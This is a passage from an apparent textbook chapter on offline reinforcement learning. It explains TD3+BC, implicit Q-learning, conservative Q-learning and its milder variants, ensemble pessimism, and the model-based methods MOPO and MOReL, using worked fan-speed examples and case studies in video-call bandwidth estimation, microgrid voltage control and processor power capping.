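TD3+BC constrains only the policy. The training target for the Q-values still uses the policy's next action, with a little random noise, so the method continues to evaluate untried actions (*SelfBC*, 2024). It still works well on benchmarks. Over 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, Fujimoto and Gu report a total score of 979, compared with 595 for copying the logged actions and 764 for their own run of CQL. Training took 39 minutes, compared with more than four hours for CQL. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline, and Zhan and colleagues built their data-centre controller on a similar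 objective.

Fujimoto and Gu also found large variations in performance that average scores do not show. They ran each finished policy for ten episodes and looked at the worst one. Policies trained online with TD3 were consistent, while every offline method, including TD3+BC, produced some episodes far below its average. Results also varied sharply depending on exactly when training stopped. They suspected poor generalisation to unobserved states but did not test this. Randomness in the policy was an unlikely cause, since TD3+BC policies are deterministic. This variation matters more than a few points of average score to a plant operator, who gets one finished policy and no practice episodes.

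### Implicit Q-learning: no untried actions in training

Kostrikov and colleagues removed untried actions from value training altogether. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), needs a second network, V, which estimates the value of a state. Training alternates between two updates:

V(s): minimise the average of w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × V(s′)

The weight w is τ (tau) where Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ where it is below. Both updates use only logged actions. With τ = 0.5, the two weights are equal and V is the average value of the logged actions. A higher τ penalises underestimates more and pushes V upwards. The resulting value is called an *expectile*, and Kostrikov and colleagues proved that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action. V has its own network because a single log entry can look good by luck. The Q update first averages over the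 possible next states, so V compares actions by their average outcome.

In theory, then, IQL is a support method, but at practical settings the frequencies still count. With the operators' shares of 50%, 2% and 48%, the server room gives these values:

| τ | V |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.6 |
| 0.7 | −2.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 0.99 | 5.1 |
| 0.999 | 9.3 |
| limit as τ approaches 1 | 10 |

Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for walking robots and 0.9 for mazes, and note that higher values make training harder.

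The policy learns by copying logged actions, each weighted in proportion to exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))), so actions whose Q exceeds V count for more. With the walking-robot settings, which include β = 3, weighting raises the share of the 70% action from 2% to 43%. The 60% action still has the largest share, at 54%, so a controller that always takes the most likely action would run at 60%. The maze settings, with β = 10 and a cap of 100 on each weight, raise the share of the 70% action to 69%.

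On D4RL's walking robots, IQL, CQL and TD3+BC scored about the same, with totals of 692, 698 and 677 over nine datasets. They differed more on mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. The logs for the bigger mazes contain few or no good complete routes, so the program has to join pieces of different runs. IQL scored 378 out of about 600, compared with 304 for CQL, 164 for TD3+BC and 100 for simply copying the logged actions.

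Weighted copying may be the weaker part of IQL. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained value functions by IQL and other methods and derived policies from them in different ways. Maximising the value with a copying term, much as TD3+BC does, matched or beat weighted copying in 15 of 16 settings. They also found that existing methods often act almost optimally in states like the logged ones, and that the policy's accuracy in new states limits the score. This limit applies to IQL too, because although its values never depend on untried actions, its policy network still outputs an action in every state the plant reaches.

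### Bandwidth estimation in Microsoft Teams

IQL has since been used at large scale in video calls. The receiving device estimates how much network capacity is free, and the sender sets its audio and video bitrates accordingly. Overestimates cause congestion and frozen pictures, while underestimates waste capacity. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned estimator that Microsoft now uses in Teams.

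The logs came from about one million real calls, in which a rule-based estimator built around a Kalman filter made the decisions. The state consists of statistics such as delay, jitter and packet loss over recent intervals of 60 and 600 milliseconds. The action is the bandwidth estimate, and the reward is a weighted sum of predicted audio and video quality. Microsoft trained the quality predictors on human raters' scores of sample recordings.

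Khairy and colleagues changed IQL in two main ways. They gave the policy a memory of recent readings, because a single set of readings reveals little about the rest of the network. They also replaced the single numbers for Q and V with distributions, each a mixture of three bell curves, because the same estimate can lead to a good call on one device and a poor one on another. To save computation, their loss compares every curve in one mixture with every curve in the other. That loss is smallest when the Q-network's three curves coincide, so much of the intended variety may be lost in training. On D4RL, the modified method scored about the same as ordinary IQL.

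Microsoft first ran the estimator in the background, then expanded its use in stages. The final test lasted two weeks and randomly assigned more than 25 million calls to the old or the new estimator. Among the calls that users rated, the share rated poor fell from 1.80% to 1.60%, a relative fall of 11.41%. Khairy and colleagues had chosen this as their main measure in advance. The p-value of 0.022 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 21% for the relative fall, so we can be fairly confident that the new estimator reduced poor ratings, but not of how much. Predicted video quality rose by only 0.05% and audio quality hardly changed, although the estimator had learned to maximise both. Averages over millions of mostly good calls may hide improvements in a few bad ones, but we can't confirm this from the published figures.

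The live test compared the new estimator only with the Kalman filter. Other learned methods appear in a laboratory comparison on 30 emulated network profiles, where the filter's rewards ranged from about 1.4 to 4.3. For each learned method, the researchers shortlisted the three saved versions whose actions came closest to the filter's, tried them in the emulator and reported the best. Averaged over the profiles, the gains were:

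| Method | Average gain in reward over the Kalman filter |
|---|---|
| Copying the filter | 0.03 |
| IQL | 0.06 |
| TD3+BC | 0.07 |
| Microsoft's modified IQL | 0.08 |

Learning from rewards therefore gave better results than copying, while the choice among the three offline methods mattered less. The modified version was the most consistent, falling no more than 0.008 short of the filter on any profile.

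### Would a simple regressor do?

Song and Meo (2025), in *Debunking Reinforcement Learning for Bandwidth Estimation in Real-Time Communications*, argue that this task does not need reinforcement learning. In their view, the available bandwidth is most of the information a sender needs, so the program should simply predict it. They trained a small four-layer network to do so in an emulator. The network first learned from calls in which an ideal estimator, called Prophet, had access to the true bandwidth and reported about 90% of it. It then made its own estimates in emulated calls and learned from the error in each one.

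On 163 recorded bandwidth traces, the regressor averaged 83.9 on a score that combines link use, delay and packet loss. The three offline methods, all winners in a 2024 competition on bandwidth estimation, scored between 77.3 and 80.5. A method trained by trial and error scored 81.2, and Google's widely used rule-based method scored 68.2. The regressor trained in about half an hour, compared with six hours for the offline methods.

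This comparison favours the regressor because it was trained in the emulator, which the offline methods could not be, and because the offline methods were trained to maximise audio and video quality instead of the test score. When Song and Meo retrained the offline methods on Prophet's data with network-based rewards, the best of them reached 82.9, within a point of the regressor.

The result is still a good argument against using offline reinforcement learning where an emulator is accurate and the right answer is known. On live calls the right answer is not known, because nobody can directly observe the spare capacity of an internet path. Song and Meo did not test Microsoft's estimator or run their own estimator on real calls, and Khairy and colleagues did not test a regressor. Microsoft's trial is good evidence that a constrained policy can improve on an incumbent in live service, but it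 does not show whether a simpler program could have done the same.

### The incumbent's habits

Critics have long objected that a behaviour constraint ties the controller to the incumbent's past behaviour. Early evidence supports them. In the Atari tests of *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, even the methods designed for offline use failed to beat the policy that generated the data. Song and Meo make the same complaint about bandwidth estimators. When they retrained the three offline methods on Prophet's data instead of the older estimators', two gained between two and four points, while the third lost more than four. The rewards also changed, so better examples may explain only part of the gains. Microsoft's shortlist added a similar tie by favouring versions close to the old filter.

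Defenders of support constraints and IQL reply that the logs must contain good actions, but the logged behaviour need not be good on average. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a small U-shaped maze. Their data contained one ideal run and 99 runs of random moves, and a quarter of all moves sent the program to a random square. A method that estimated the value of the average behaviour and improved on it once produced a poor policy. IQL, with τ = 0.95, recovered close to optimal values. It could also combine good moves from different runs, so its policy could be better than any single run in the data.

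That reply depends on variety in the logged actions, and random moves supply plenty of it. If the old controller followed a fixed rule, the logs show only one action for each state, and a strict support constraint leaves the new controller no choice. In practice, similar readings often accompany different commands, because the old controller used information that the logs lack or because someone changed its settings over the years. A constrained program can learn from these differences, but it may credit the action with an effect that had a hidden cause. On Gao and Yu's largest feeder, capacitor 3 stays disconnected throughout the logs, so there are no such differences to learn from. A strictly constrained controller will also leave it disconnected, even if connecting it would be better.

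## Conservative Q-learning: lowering the value of untried actions

A behaviour constraint stops the controller from acting on the wrong guess of 13 for the 40% fan speed but leaves the guess unchanged. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) corrects the guess. The policy may choose any action, but training gives untried actions low values, so the policy is unlikely to choose them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding this to standard programs took only about 20 extra lines of code.

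### The training objective

Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the network to reduce a single quantity, the Bellman error. CQL adds two terms and minimises

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average logged Q(s, a)] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

where the program averages everything over the states in the logs.

The last term is the Bellman error, the squared difference between the Q-value of a logged action and its usual target. If α (alpha) is zero, only this term remains and the program is ordinary Q-learning.

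The first term in the brackets is the *log-sum-exp*. The program takes the exponential of the Q-value of every action available to the controller in state s, whether or not the logs contain it, adds up the results and takes the natural logarithm of the sum. Exponentials magnify differences, so the result is close to the largest Q-value. For the values 9, 10, 8 and 13, it is 13.07. Reducing this term therefore mostly lowers the highest Q-value.

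The second term is the average Q-value of the actions in the logs. It has a minus sign, so minimising the objective raises this average. Without the second term, the first would also lower the values of well-documented actions. The weight α sets how strongly the two terms count relative to the Bellman error.

If actions are continuous, the program can't add up infinitely many exponentials, so it estimates the sum from a sample of actions. Kumar and colleagues found that this estimate becomes noisy when an action consists of many numbers, such as the 22 fan and valve settings in a server room. For such cases they offer a variant that samples from the previous version of the policy.

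### One training step in the server room

Suppose the fan ran at 60% for a quarter of the logged steps, 70% for half and 80% for the remaining quarter. The average logged Q-value is then 9.25, and the bracketed term is 13.07 − 9.25 = 3.82.

The downward push on each action is its exponential divided by the sum of all four. The upward push is its share of the logs. The Bellman error adds its own push, which is the action's share of the logs times the distance to its target. The targets are still the inflated 11.7, 12.7 and 10.7. With α = 1, a step size of 1 and a separate cell for each value, one step gives:

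| Fan speed | Share of logs | Share of downward push | Net change from the two new terms | Change from the Bellman error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1/4 | 1.7% | +0.23 | +0.68 | 9.91 |
| 70% | 1/2 | 4.6% | +0.45 | +1.35 | 11.80 |
| 80% | 1/4 | 0.6% | +0.24 | +0.68 | 8.92 |
| 40% | 0 | 93.0% | −0.93 | 0 | 12.07 |

The untried speed receives 93% of the downward push on the estimated values, and the logs contain no examples of it that would raise its value again. In this step, its lead in estimated value over the 70% speed shrinks from 3 to 0.27. After a second step, the 70% speed has the higher value, 11.94 compared with 11.55.

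With further steps, the value of 40% keeps falling, but more and more slowly, and stops affecting the others. The other values approach 8.1 for 70%, 7.3 for 60% and 6.7 for 80%. All three are below their optimal values of 10, 9 and 8, but they are in the right order, so the controller runs the fan at 70%. In a real network the values share weights, so they can't change as independently as they do in this table.

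### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues proved that CQL's estimates are, in a specific sense, too low rather than too high. Their main theorem concerns the value of a state, meaning the average of its Q-values weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

estimated value of s ≤ true value of s − α × (accumulated D) + (accumulated sampling error)

D(s) = sum over actions of π(a|s) × [π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1]

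Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learned policy takes action a in state s, and π_β(a|s) is the fraction of logged actions in state s that are a. "Accumulated" means summed over the states the policy goes on to visit, discounted once per step. D, the Pearson χ² (chi-squared) divergence, is zero if the policy copies the logs exactly and positive otherwise.

The theorem has several conditions. The logs must contain the state and, at least once, every action available to the controller there. The downward push must apply to the actions of the policy whose value the program is estimating. Each value must have its own cell, as in a table. α must be large enough for the second term to outweigh the sampling error, which shrinks as the logs grow. If the policy changes during training, it must change slowly. Kumar and colleagues extended the result to linear models and to a simplified theory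 of neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

The condition on logged actions excludes the server room as it stands, because the 40% action has a share of zero and D would be infinite for any policy that used it. This gap matters less than it seems, because in a table no logged data counteracts the penalty that lowers the action's value.

A more important limit is that the theorem bounds an average, not each Q-value. For example, a policy might run the fan at 60% on 28% of steps, at 70% on 50% and at 80% on 22%, which is close to what the logs contain. With α = 1 and no sampling error, the estimated value of the state is 0.07 too low, consistent with the bound, but the Q-value of 80% is about 0.06 too high. Kumar and colleagues deliberately accepted such errors. Without the term that raises the Q-values of logged actions, the method bounds every Q-value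 in the logged states, but its estimates are much lower than necessary.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares predicted values with the rewards that the trained policies earned on three D4RL datasets for the one-legged Hopper. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43, and those of a version without the term that raises the values of actions in the dataset were too low by 23 to 157. BEAR, which constrains the policy instead, overestimated by 4 to 1,399.

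Both the theorem and the penalty apply only to states in the logs. Training never directly lowers values in unlogged states, and the network's outputs there are again a by-product of fitting the logged data.

### Rare actions and excessive pessimism

The formula for D also explains CQL's best-known fault, excessive pessimism. For a policy that always takes the same action, D is 1 divided by that action's share of the logs, minus 1, so it is 1 for a speed that makes up half the logs and 49 for a speed that makes up 2%. In the server room, discounting multiplies the penalty by 10, so even α = 0.1 lowers the estimated value of always running at the rarer speed by 49, when the true value of the best policy is only 10.

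Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the best speed, 70%, makes up only 2% of the logs. With α = 1, the log-sum-exp version of CQL ranks 70% last among the three logged speeds, and the controller runs at 60%. CQL ranks 70% first only if α is below about 0.05. The logs contain correct rewards for all three speeds, so this failure comes entirely from CQL's penalty, which in effect lowers the value of speeds that are rare in the logs as well as those that are absent. Support constraints are designed to avoid penalising the rare ones.

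*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a matching pattern on two simulated robots, using data that mixed expert and random actions. CQL's score fell as the random share rose. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because a larger random share also means fewer expert examples, which would hurt most methods.

CQL still did far better than earlier methods on mixed data. Kumar and colleagues reported a D4RL score of 91 on one such mixture, for the two-legged Walker2d, where no other method they tested scored above 3. Its advantage over the best earlier method was mostly small on data from a single policy, which is closer to the logs of a plant with one incumbent controller.

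### Milder versions

Several later methods also lower values, but more selectively. *Mildly conservative Q-learning* (MCQ, 2022) uses a model of the logged behaviour to separate untried actions from logged ones, and lowers the values of only the untried ones.

*Strategically conservative Q-learning* (SCQ) also spares untried actions that are close to logged ones. Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, start from the observation that neural networks are fairly good at filling in values between data points and bad at extending them beyond the data. Their program minimises

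α × average Q over the policy's distant actions + ½ × Bellman error

An action is distant if it differs from the nearest action logged in that state by at least a threshold δ. If δ is 10 percentage points, the fan speed of 40% is distant because the nearest logged speed is 60%. The rarely logged 70% is not distant, and neither is 65%, which nobody has tried but lies between two logged speeds. The controller could therefore learn that 65% is better than 60% or 70%, which a strict support constraint would prevent.

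Searching the logs for the nearest action in every state is impractical, so the program uses a generative model trained to reproduce logged actions. The program treats an action as distant when the model's error in reproducing it is above the model's average error on logged actions, so some logged actions also count as distant.

Shimizu and colleagues proved that SCQ's estimates of state values can be at least as high as CQL's without exceeding the true values. They also bounded each Q-value, allowing for a small error ε. The proofs cover plants whose behaviour is linear in known features, and the bound on each Q-value depends heavily on the assumption that the estimates for nearby actions are already accurate to within ε. If a chiller behaves differently at a load between two that operators have used, the network's interpolated value may be wrong, and SCQ will not lower it.

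Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the penalty as it was and changed the training target. An ordinary target takes one reward from the logs and then relies on an estimate. Their method, conservative Peng's Q(λ) or CPQL, follows the logged sequence for several steps and mixes in the rewards that actually came next:

target at step i = rᵢ + γ × [(1 − λ) × estimated value at step i + 1 + λ × target at step i + 1]

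With λ = 0, this is the ordinary target. As λ approaches 1, the estimates matter less and the result approaches the value of the old controller's behaviour. For values of λ between 0 and 1, the result is the value of a mixed policy that follows the old controller with probability λ at each step.

In the server room with logged shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the guess of 13 raised the target for 70% from 10 to 12.7 under the ordinary update. With λ = 0.7 and long logged sequences, the target is 10.9. A weaker penalty is then enough to correct the remaining overestimate, and on Walker2d, CPQL kept its scores at small values of α where CQL's collapsed. The drawback is a bias towards the incumbent. If every guess were correct, the same target would be 8.7 instead of 10, because the logs include many steps at 60% and 80%.

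Kim and Oh compare total D4RL scores, partly from their own runs and partly from earlier publications:

| Method | 15 walking and running datasets | 8 robot-hand datasets | 6 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 1,010 | 94 | 304 |
| IQL | 1,033 | 118 | 378 |
| MCQ | 1,188 | 124 | 278 |
| CPQL | 1,252 | 167 | 398 |

MCQ performs much better than CQL on the first two groups but worse on the mazes, so milder pessimism is not always better. Kim and Oh warn that CPQL may perform poorly on low-quality data, where following the logged sequence means repeating poor decisions. Their guarantee that the resulting policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy also applies to the mixed policy, in which the old controller makes a share λ of the decisions.

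### Pessimism from disagreement

CQL lowers values according to how often an action appears in the logs, whereas a *critic ensemble* lowers them according to how uncertain the values seem. The program trains several Q-networks, or critics, on the same data from different starting weights and uses the lowest of their estimates. When the logs contain plenty of data on an action, the estimates should be similar, so the lowest will be close to the average. When the logs contain little, the estimates may differ, and the lowest can be well below the average.

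If the critics' estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of N estimates is on average about c standard deviations below the mean, where c depends only on N. *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation that gives a c of 0.6 for two critics and 1.56 for ten. Suppose the estimates average 13 for the 40% fan speed, with a standard deviation of 4, and 10 for 70%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With two critics, the lowest estimates average about 10.6 for 40% and 9.9 for 70%, so the controller still chooses 40%. With ten, they average about 6.8 and 9.7, so it chooses 70%.

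The method fails if the critics share the same mistake, which is a realistic worry because they have the same design and data. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 4, ten critics would value 40% at 11.4 and the controller would choose it. In the Hopper comparison, Kumar and colleagues also tested using the lowest estimate from 2, 4, 10 and 20 critics. Even with 20 critics, this overestimated by more than 2,000 on every dataset, and by 885,000 on one.

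Kai and colleagues used an ensemble more cautiously in RBWE, a bandwidth estimator for video calls. They built RBWE on implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates untried actions in training, so the ensemble's ten critics mainly lower the values of rare or corrupted log entries. The training data came from Microsoft Teams calls handled by several estimators that behaved differently, so the policy outputs a mixture of four bell curves instead of one.

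The program applies pessimism in two more ways when the estimator is running. It finds the most likely action under the mixture and subtracts a margin, which is larger when the curve around that action is wider. If the standard deviation of the ten critics' outputs exceeds 40% of their average, the program also discards the learned estimate and uses the one from Google Congestion Control (GCC), the widely deployed rule-based method.

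Kai and colleagues first replayed 9,405 emulated calls and compared each estimate with the true capacity:

| Estimator | Overestimation error | Underestimation error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBWE | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| The logged estimators | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Schaferct, an earlier offline method | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

RBWE's estimates were no more accurate overall than the logged ones. It made smaller overestimates and larger underestimates, which is the intended effect of pessimism. This trade-off is sensible on a network where overestimates cause congestion.

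Kai and colleagues then let the estimators control about 400 emulated calls, but ran none over real networks. On a quality score combining network and video measures, RBWE averaged 67.6, compared with 66.0 for Schaferct and 65.9 for GCC. The difference was larger among the worst calls, where the 10th percentile was 60.0 for RBWE, 56.1 for Schaferct and 50.6 for GCC. However, RBWE had clearly longer delays than GCC. The ensemble's contribution is unknown because the researchers did not test RBWE without it or report how often the program fell back on GCC.

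### Mowgli: learning from a rule that reacts late

Engineers have applied CQL itself to infrastructure, and two of the three studies below include tests on real equipment. In *Mowgli* (2025), Agarwal, Pan and colleagues trained a controller for video calls using only GCC's logs. GCC reacts slowly, which makes its logs more useful for training than would be expected from a single fixed rule. In one example, it took 3 seconds to reduce its sending rate after the bandwidth dropped, and in another it took 40 seconds to use the extra capacity after the bandwidth rose. Its logs therefore show the results of both high and low sending rates under similar network conditions.

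Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much this variety could improve calls. They gave a program perfect knowledge of the network but allowed it only the rates that GCC had used in the same call. Reordering those rates raised the average video bitrate by 19% and cut freezes by 80%.

Mowgli has to find a better order without that knowledge. Its state covers one second of statistics such as delay, packet loss and its own previous action, and its action is to set a new target bitrate about every 50 milliseconds. The reward is twice the rescaled throughput, minus the rescaled delay and the packet loss. Training combines soft actor-critic with the CQL penalty, at α = 0.01. The critic predicts a distribution of outcomes instead of one number, because the same bitrate can succeed or fail depending on later network conditions.

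Agarwal and colleagues had no access to a production service, so they generated logs by running GCC over recorded bandwidth traces from American broadband lines and Norwegian 3G networks. They kept a fifth of the traces for testing. In these emulated calls, Mowgli raised video bitrates by 15% to 39% at the percentiles they reported. In the worst tenth of calls, the picture froze for at least 7.1% of the time with GCC and at least 2.9% with Mowgli. The corresponding figure for a controller that learned by trial and error was 2.4%, but during its training 43% of calls froze more than they would have with GCC.

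Removing the CQL penalty made the 90th-percentile freeze rate about 11 times as high. Among the infrastructure results in this section, this is the most direct evidence that pessimism matters, because the rest of the program stayed the same. Removing the prediction of a distribution instead raised the rate roughly tenfold. Plain copying gave lower bitrates than GCC. Critic regularized regression, which favours the logged actions with the highest estimated values, also gave lower bitrates and froze slightly more often. Microsoft's comparison found smaller differences between offline methods, but it did not include CQL.

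Mowgli's performance depends heavily on which networks are in its logs. When tested on broadband and 3G traces, a version trained on 4G and 5G traces had a median bitrate 46% lower than a version trained on broadband and 3G, and its 75th-percentile freeze rate was about 40 times as high. Training on both sets of traces largely prevented this drop in performance, which CQL's penalty had failed to do.

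In small live tests, Agarwal and colleagues trained Mowgli on eight hours of GCC calls they had collected over 4G in Princeton and San Jose, then alternated the two controllers on trains, in cars and on foot. They ran one test in the same two cities and another in New York and Nashville, each for about four hours. Bitrates were higher with Mowgli in both tests, by 2% to 21% in the new cities. Freezes were too rare to show a difference, so the large reductions in freezing have so far been shown only in emulation.

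### Voltage control on a simulated microgrid

Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation*, compared CQL with BCQ, which chooses among imitated actions. They tested both on a simulated standard 33-bus test network with solar panels, using Portuguese demand data and Belgian solar data. The controller sets how much reactive power each solar inverter supplies or absorbs, which raises or lowers the voltage nearby. The reward penalises voltage deviations and, less heavily, the use of reactive power.

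The study used three datasets. Each had 200,000 steps, equivalent to about 14 months of operation at one command every three minutes. The expert data came from a well-trained DDPG controller, the medium data from the same controller with 5% noise, and the poor data from random actions. The average total reward per episode was −5.7 for the expert data, −15.8 for the medium data and −85.4 for the poor data. In the medium data, the average reward per step was only −0.07 but the standard deviation was 2.6, so most steps must have gone well and a few very badly.

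On the poor and medium data, CQL kept every bus within 5% of its target voltage more of the time than BCQ did and had smaller average deviations, with the largest difference on the medium data. On the expert data both did well, though CQL was slightly steadier. BCQ is weak on random data because it chooses among ten imitations of random actions, which will seldom include good settings for several inverters at once.

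The study supports CQL over BCQ more strongly than it supports pessimism itself. Yang and Zhu did not test an uncorrected program, and random data leave few actions untried. Their pseudocode for CQL also includes BCQ's generative model, but their list of CQL settings does not, so the two programs may have been more similar than CQL and BCQ usually are. None of the datasets came from the fixed rules that most feeders use.

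### Power caps on a computing node

In *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency*, Raj, Perarnau and colleagues (2026) used CQL to limit the power of a processor. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory lose little speed when the processor gets less power, so a controller that recognises them can save energy by lowering the power while they run. Each second, the controller reads five numbers: the program's rate of progress, the power drawn, and three measures of how the processor is spending its time. It then chooses one of 16 power caps between 78 and 165 watts. The reward is the cube of progress divided by power, rescaled for each program.

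The dataset has only 1,291 entries, about 22 minutes of operation, and the Q-network has layers of 10 neurons. So little data was enough partly because Raj and colleagues set the power caps at random while collecting it and made sure that all 16 occurred. Random caps also suit CQL, because when each cap appears roughly equally often, the penalty is about the same for all of them and hardly affects their ranking. Few plants allow such experiments, but a bad power cap on a computing node only slows a program down.

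They tested the controller on a real server node with 12 benchmark programs, six of which were not in the training data. The averages are relative to running without a cap:

| Controller | Energy saved | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| Conventional feedback controller, tuned for each program | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Offline learning from instruction counts alone | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Linux's "ondemand" frequency control | −3.8% | 7.7% |

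A fixed cap at the lowest setting is a simpler but more demanding baseline. Its published results average a 20.7% energy saving and a 13.5% slowdown. The learned controller saved about as much energy with roughly half the slowdown, but this estimate is rough because the fixed-cap results varied much more from run to run.

The controller saved an average of 23% on six unseen programs, but four of them are variants of STREAM, a memory test, and the training data included two other variants. On the two unrelated programs, it saved 1.4% and 8.3%. Raj and colleagues did not test the same controller without the CQL penalty. Because the data included every cap, an ordinary Q-learning program might have done as well.

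## Penalties for uncertainty in a learned model of the plant

Methods that use behaviour constraints or CQL learn only from states in the logs. A method with a learned model of the plant can also learn from states outside the logs, because the model predicts the results of commands that nobody has given. Those predictions may be badly wrong, so most such methods reduce the reward wherever the model seems unreliable.

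### From logs to imagined operation

The program first fits a neural network to the logs to predict the next state and the reward from a state and an action. This is ordinary prediction without bootstrapping, because each log entry contains the correct answer. Most methods train an ensemble of such networks from different starting weights.

The program then generates *rollouts*, which are sequences of imagined steps. It picks a state from the logs, takes the current policy's action, and uses one of the networks to predict the next state and reward. It repeats this from the predicted state, often for only one to five steps, because each prediction builds on the last and the errors accumulate. If the model's prediction for a step appears uncertain, the program reduces that step's reward. An ordinary algorithm such as SAC then trains the Q-values and the policy on a mixture of rollouts and log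 entries. The program repeats the cycle, using the improved policy to generate new rollouts.

In the server room, the Q-value for a fan speed of 40% was a by-product of fitting the Q-values for other speeds. With a model, the program can train that Q-value directly on a predicted reward, but the Q-value is only as accurate as the prediction.

Even without a penalty, a model can help a lot. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared MBPO, which uses a model without a penalty, with SAC trained on the logs alone. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On data from the training history of a Hopper policy, MBPO scored 50 and SAC scored 2. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) found that unpenalised training did about as well as the early behaviour constraints BCQ and BEAR. But on three of the four robots tested, performance could fall quickly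 after a few hundred policy updates, probably because the policy had learned to exploit the model's errors.

### MOPO: subtracting the uncertainty

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) trains the policy on a penalised reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an ensemble predicts the reward for each fan speed in the server room, and u is the standard deviation of its predictions. A slow fan uses little power and the logs contain no overheating, so the average prediction for 40% is an attractive 2. With λ = 1, the rewards are:

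| Fan speed | Average predicted reward | u | Penalised reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 80% | −1 | 0.1 | −1.1 | −1 |
| 40% | 2 | 3 | −1 | −7 |

Without the penalty, the controller would always run at 40%, which has a predicted total of 20 but an actual total of −70. With the penalty, it runs at 70%, which has a predicted total of 9 and an actual total of 10.

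The penalised reward for 40% is still 6 too high. A λ of 0.35 is enough to make the controller choose 70%, but lowering the penalised reward for 40% to the actual −7 requires a λ of 3. A penalty can therefore lead to the right choice even when it is smaller than the model's error.

MOPO's theoretical guarantee does require the penalty to cover the error. For a given policy, let V(s′) be the actual total reward that it would earn on the plant from state s′. For each step, let G be the average of V over the next states that the model predicts, minus its average over the next states that the plant would produce. The proof starts from an exact identity:

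total reward in the model − total reward on the plant = γ × discounted sum of G along the model's rollouts

V is unknown, but its absolute value is at most r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible absolute reward. G is therefore at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the model's and the plant's probabilities for the next state. If u is at least that distance and λ is γ × r_max/(1 − γ), the penalties add up to at least the overestimate, so the penalised total is a lower bound on what the policy will earn on the plant.

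Yu and colleagues also proved that the learned policy's actual total reward is at least that of any other policy, minus 2λ times the total uncertainty along that other policy's path through the model. The model was trained on the behaviour policy's data, so this uncertainty should be small for the behaviour policy, and the learned policy should not do much worse than it. If the model is perfect and u is zero everywhere, the learned policy is the best possible.

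The λ in the proof is very large. With rewards of at most 1, it is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. In practice, the user chooses λ.

A more serious difficulty is the premise that u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, including those absent from the logs. The logs cannot confirm this for an untried action. In practice, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output, and they acknowledged that this choice has no theoretical guarantee. This value mainly reflects the randomness each network predicts in the plant, whereas later methods more often measure how much the networks' predictions differ.

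The premise has stayed the same through these changes. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that ensemble heuristics substitute for a true upper bound on the model's error. The pessimism proof in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes that the penalty is at least as large as this error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents this penalised reward as the generic form, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses it to train policies for real robots.

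On D4RL, MOPO did best on varied data, with the highest score on all three datasets that recorded a policy's training history. It was much weaker on data from a single half-trained policy, which is closer to a plant's logs. For Walker2d it scored 18, compared with 81 for a behaviour-constraint method. Yu and colleagues suspected that the actions in the data varied too little for the model to generalise well.

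MOPO's clearest advantage came when the goal changed after the data had been collected. Yu and colleagues took the training history of a simulated runner and recalculated the rewards to favour jumping. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best logged episode and 1,070 for the best method without a model. Plant operators also change their goals, such as when a new electricity tariff makes peak demand expensive, but few have logs as varied as a complete training history.

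### MOReL: ending the rollout

MOReL (model-based offline reinforcement learning) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. For each imagined step, it calculates the largest distance between the predictions of any two networks in an ensemble of four. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the step counts as unknown and the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT. HALT is *absorbing* (the rollout can never leave it), and every further step earns a reward of −κ. With κ = 7 and γ = 0.9, HALT has a value of −70, so a policy trained on these rollouts learns to avoid 40% as long as the networks' predictions for it differ by more than the threshold.

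Under MOPO, a policy can pass briefly through an uncertain region to reach a better one. This could be useful in a plant with two well-recorded operating modes and a rarely recorded changeover between them. MOReL's heavy penalty usually rules out such a crossing.

Kidambi and colleagues proved an approximate lower bound. If the model predicts the starting states correctly,

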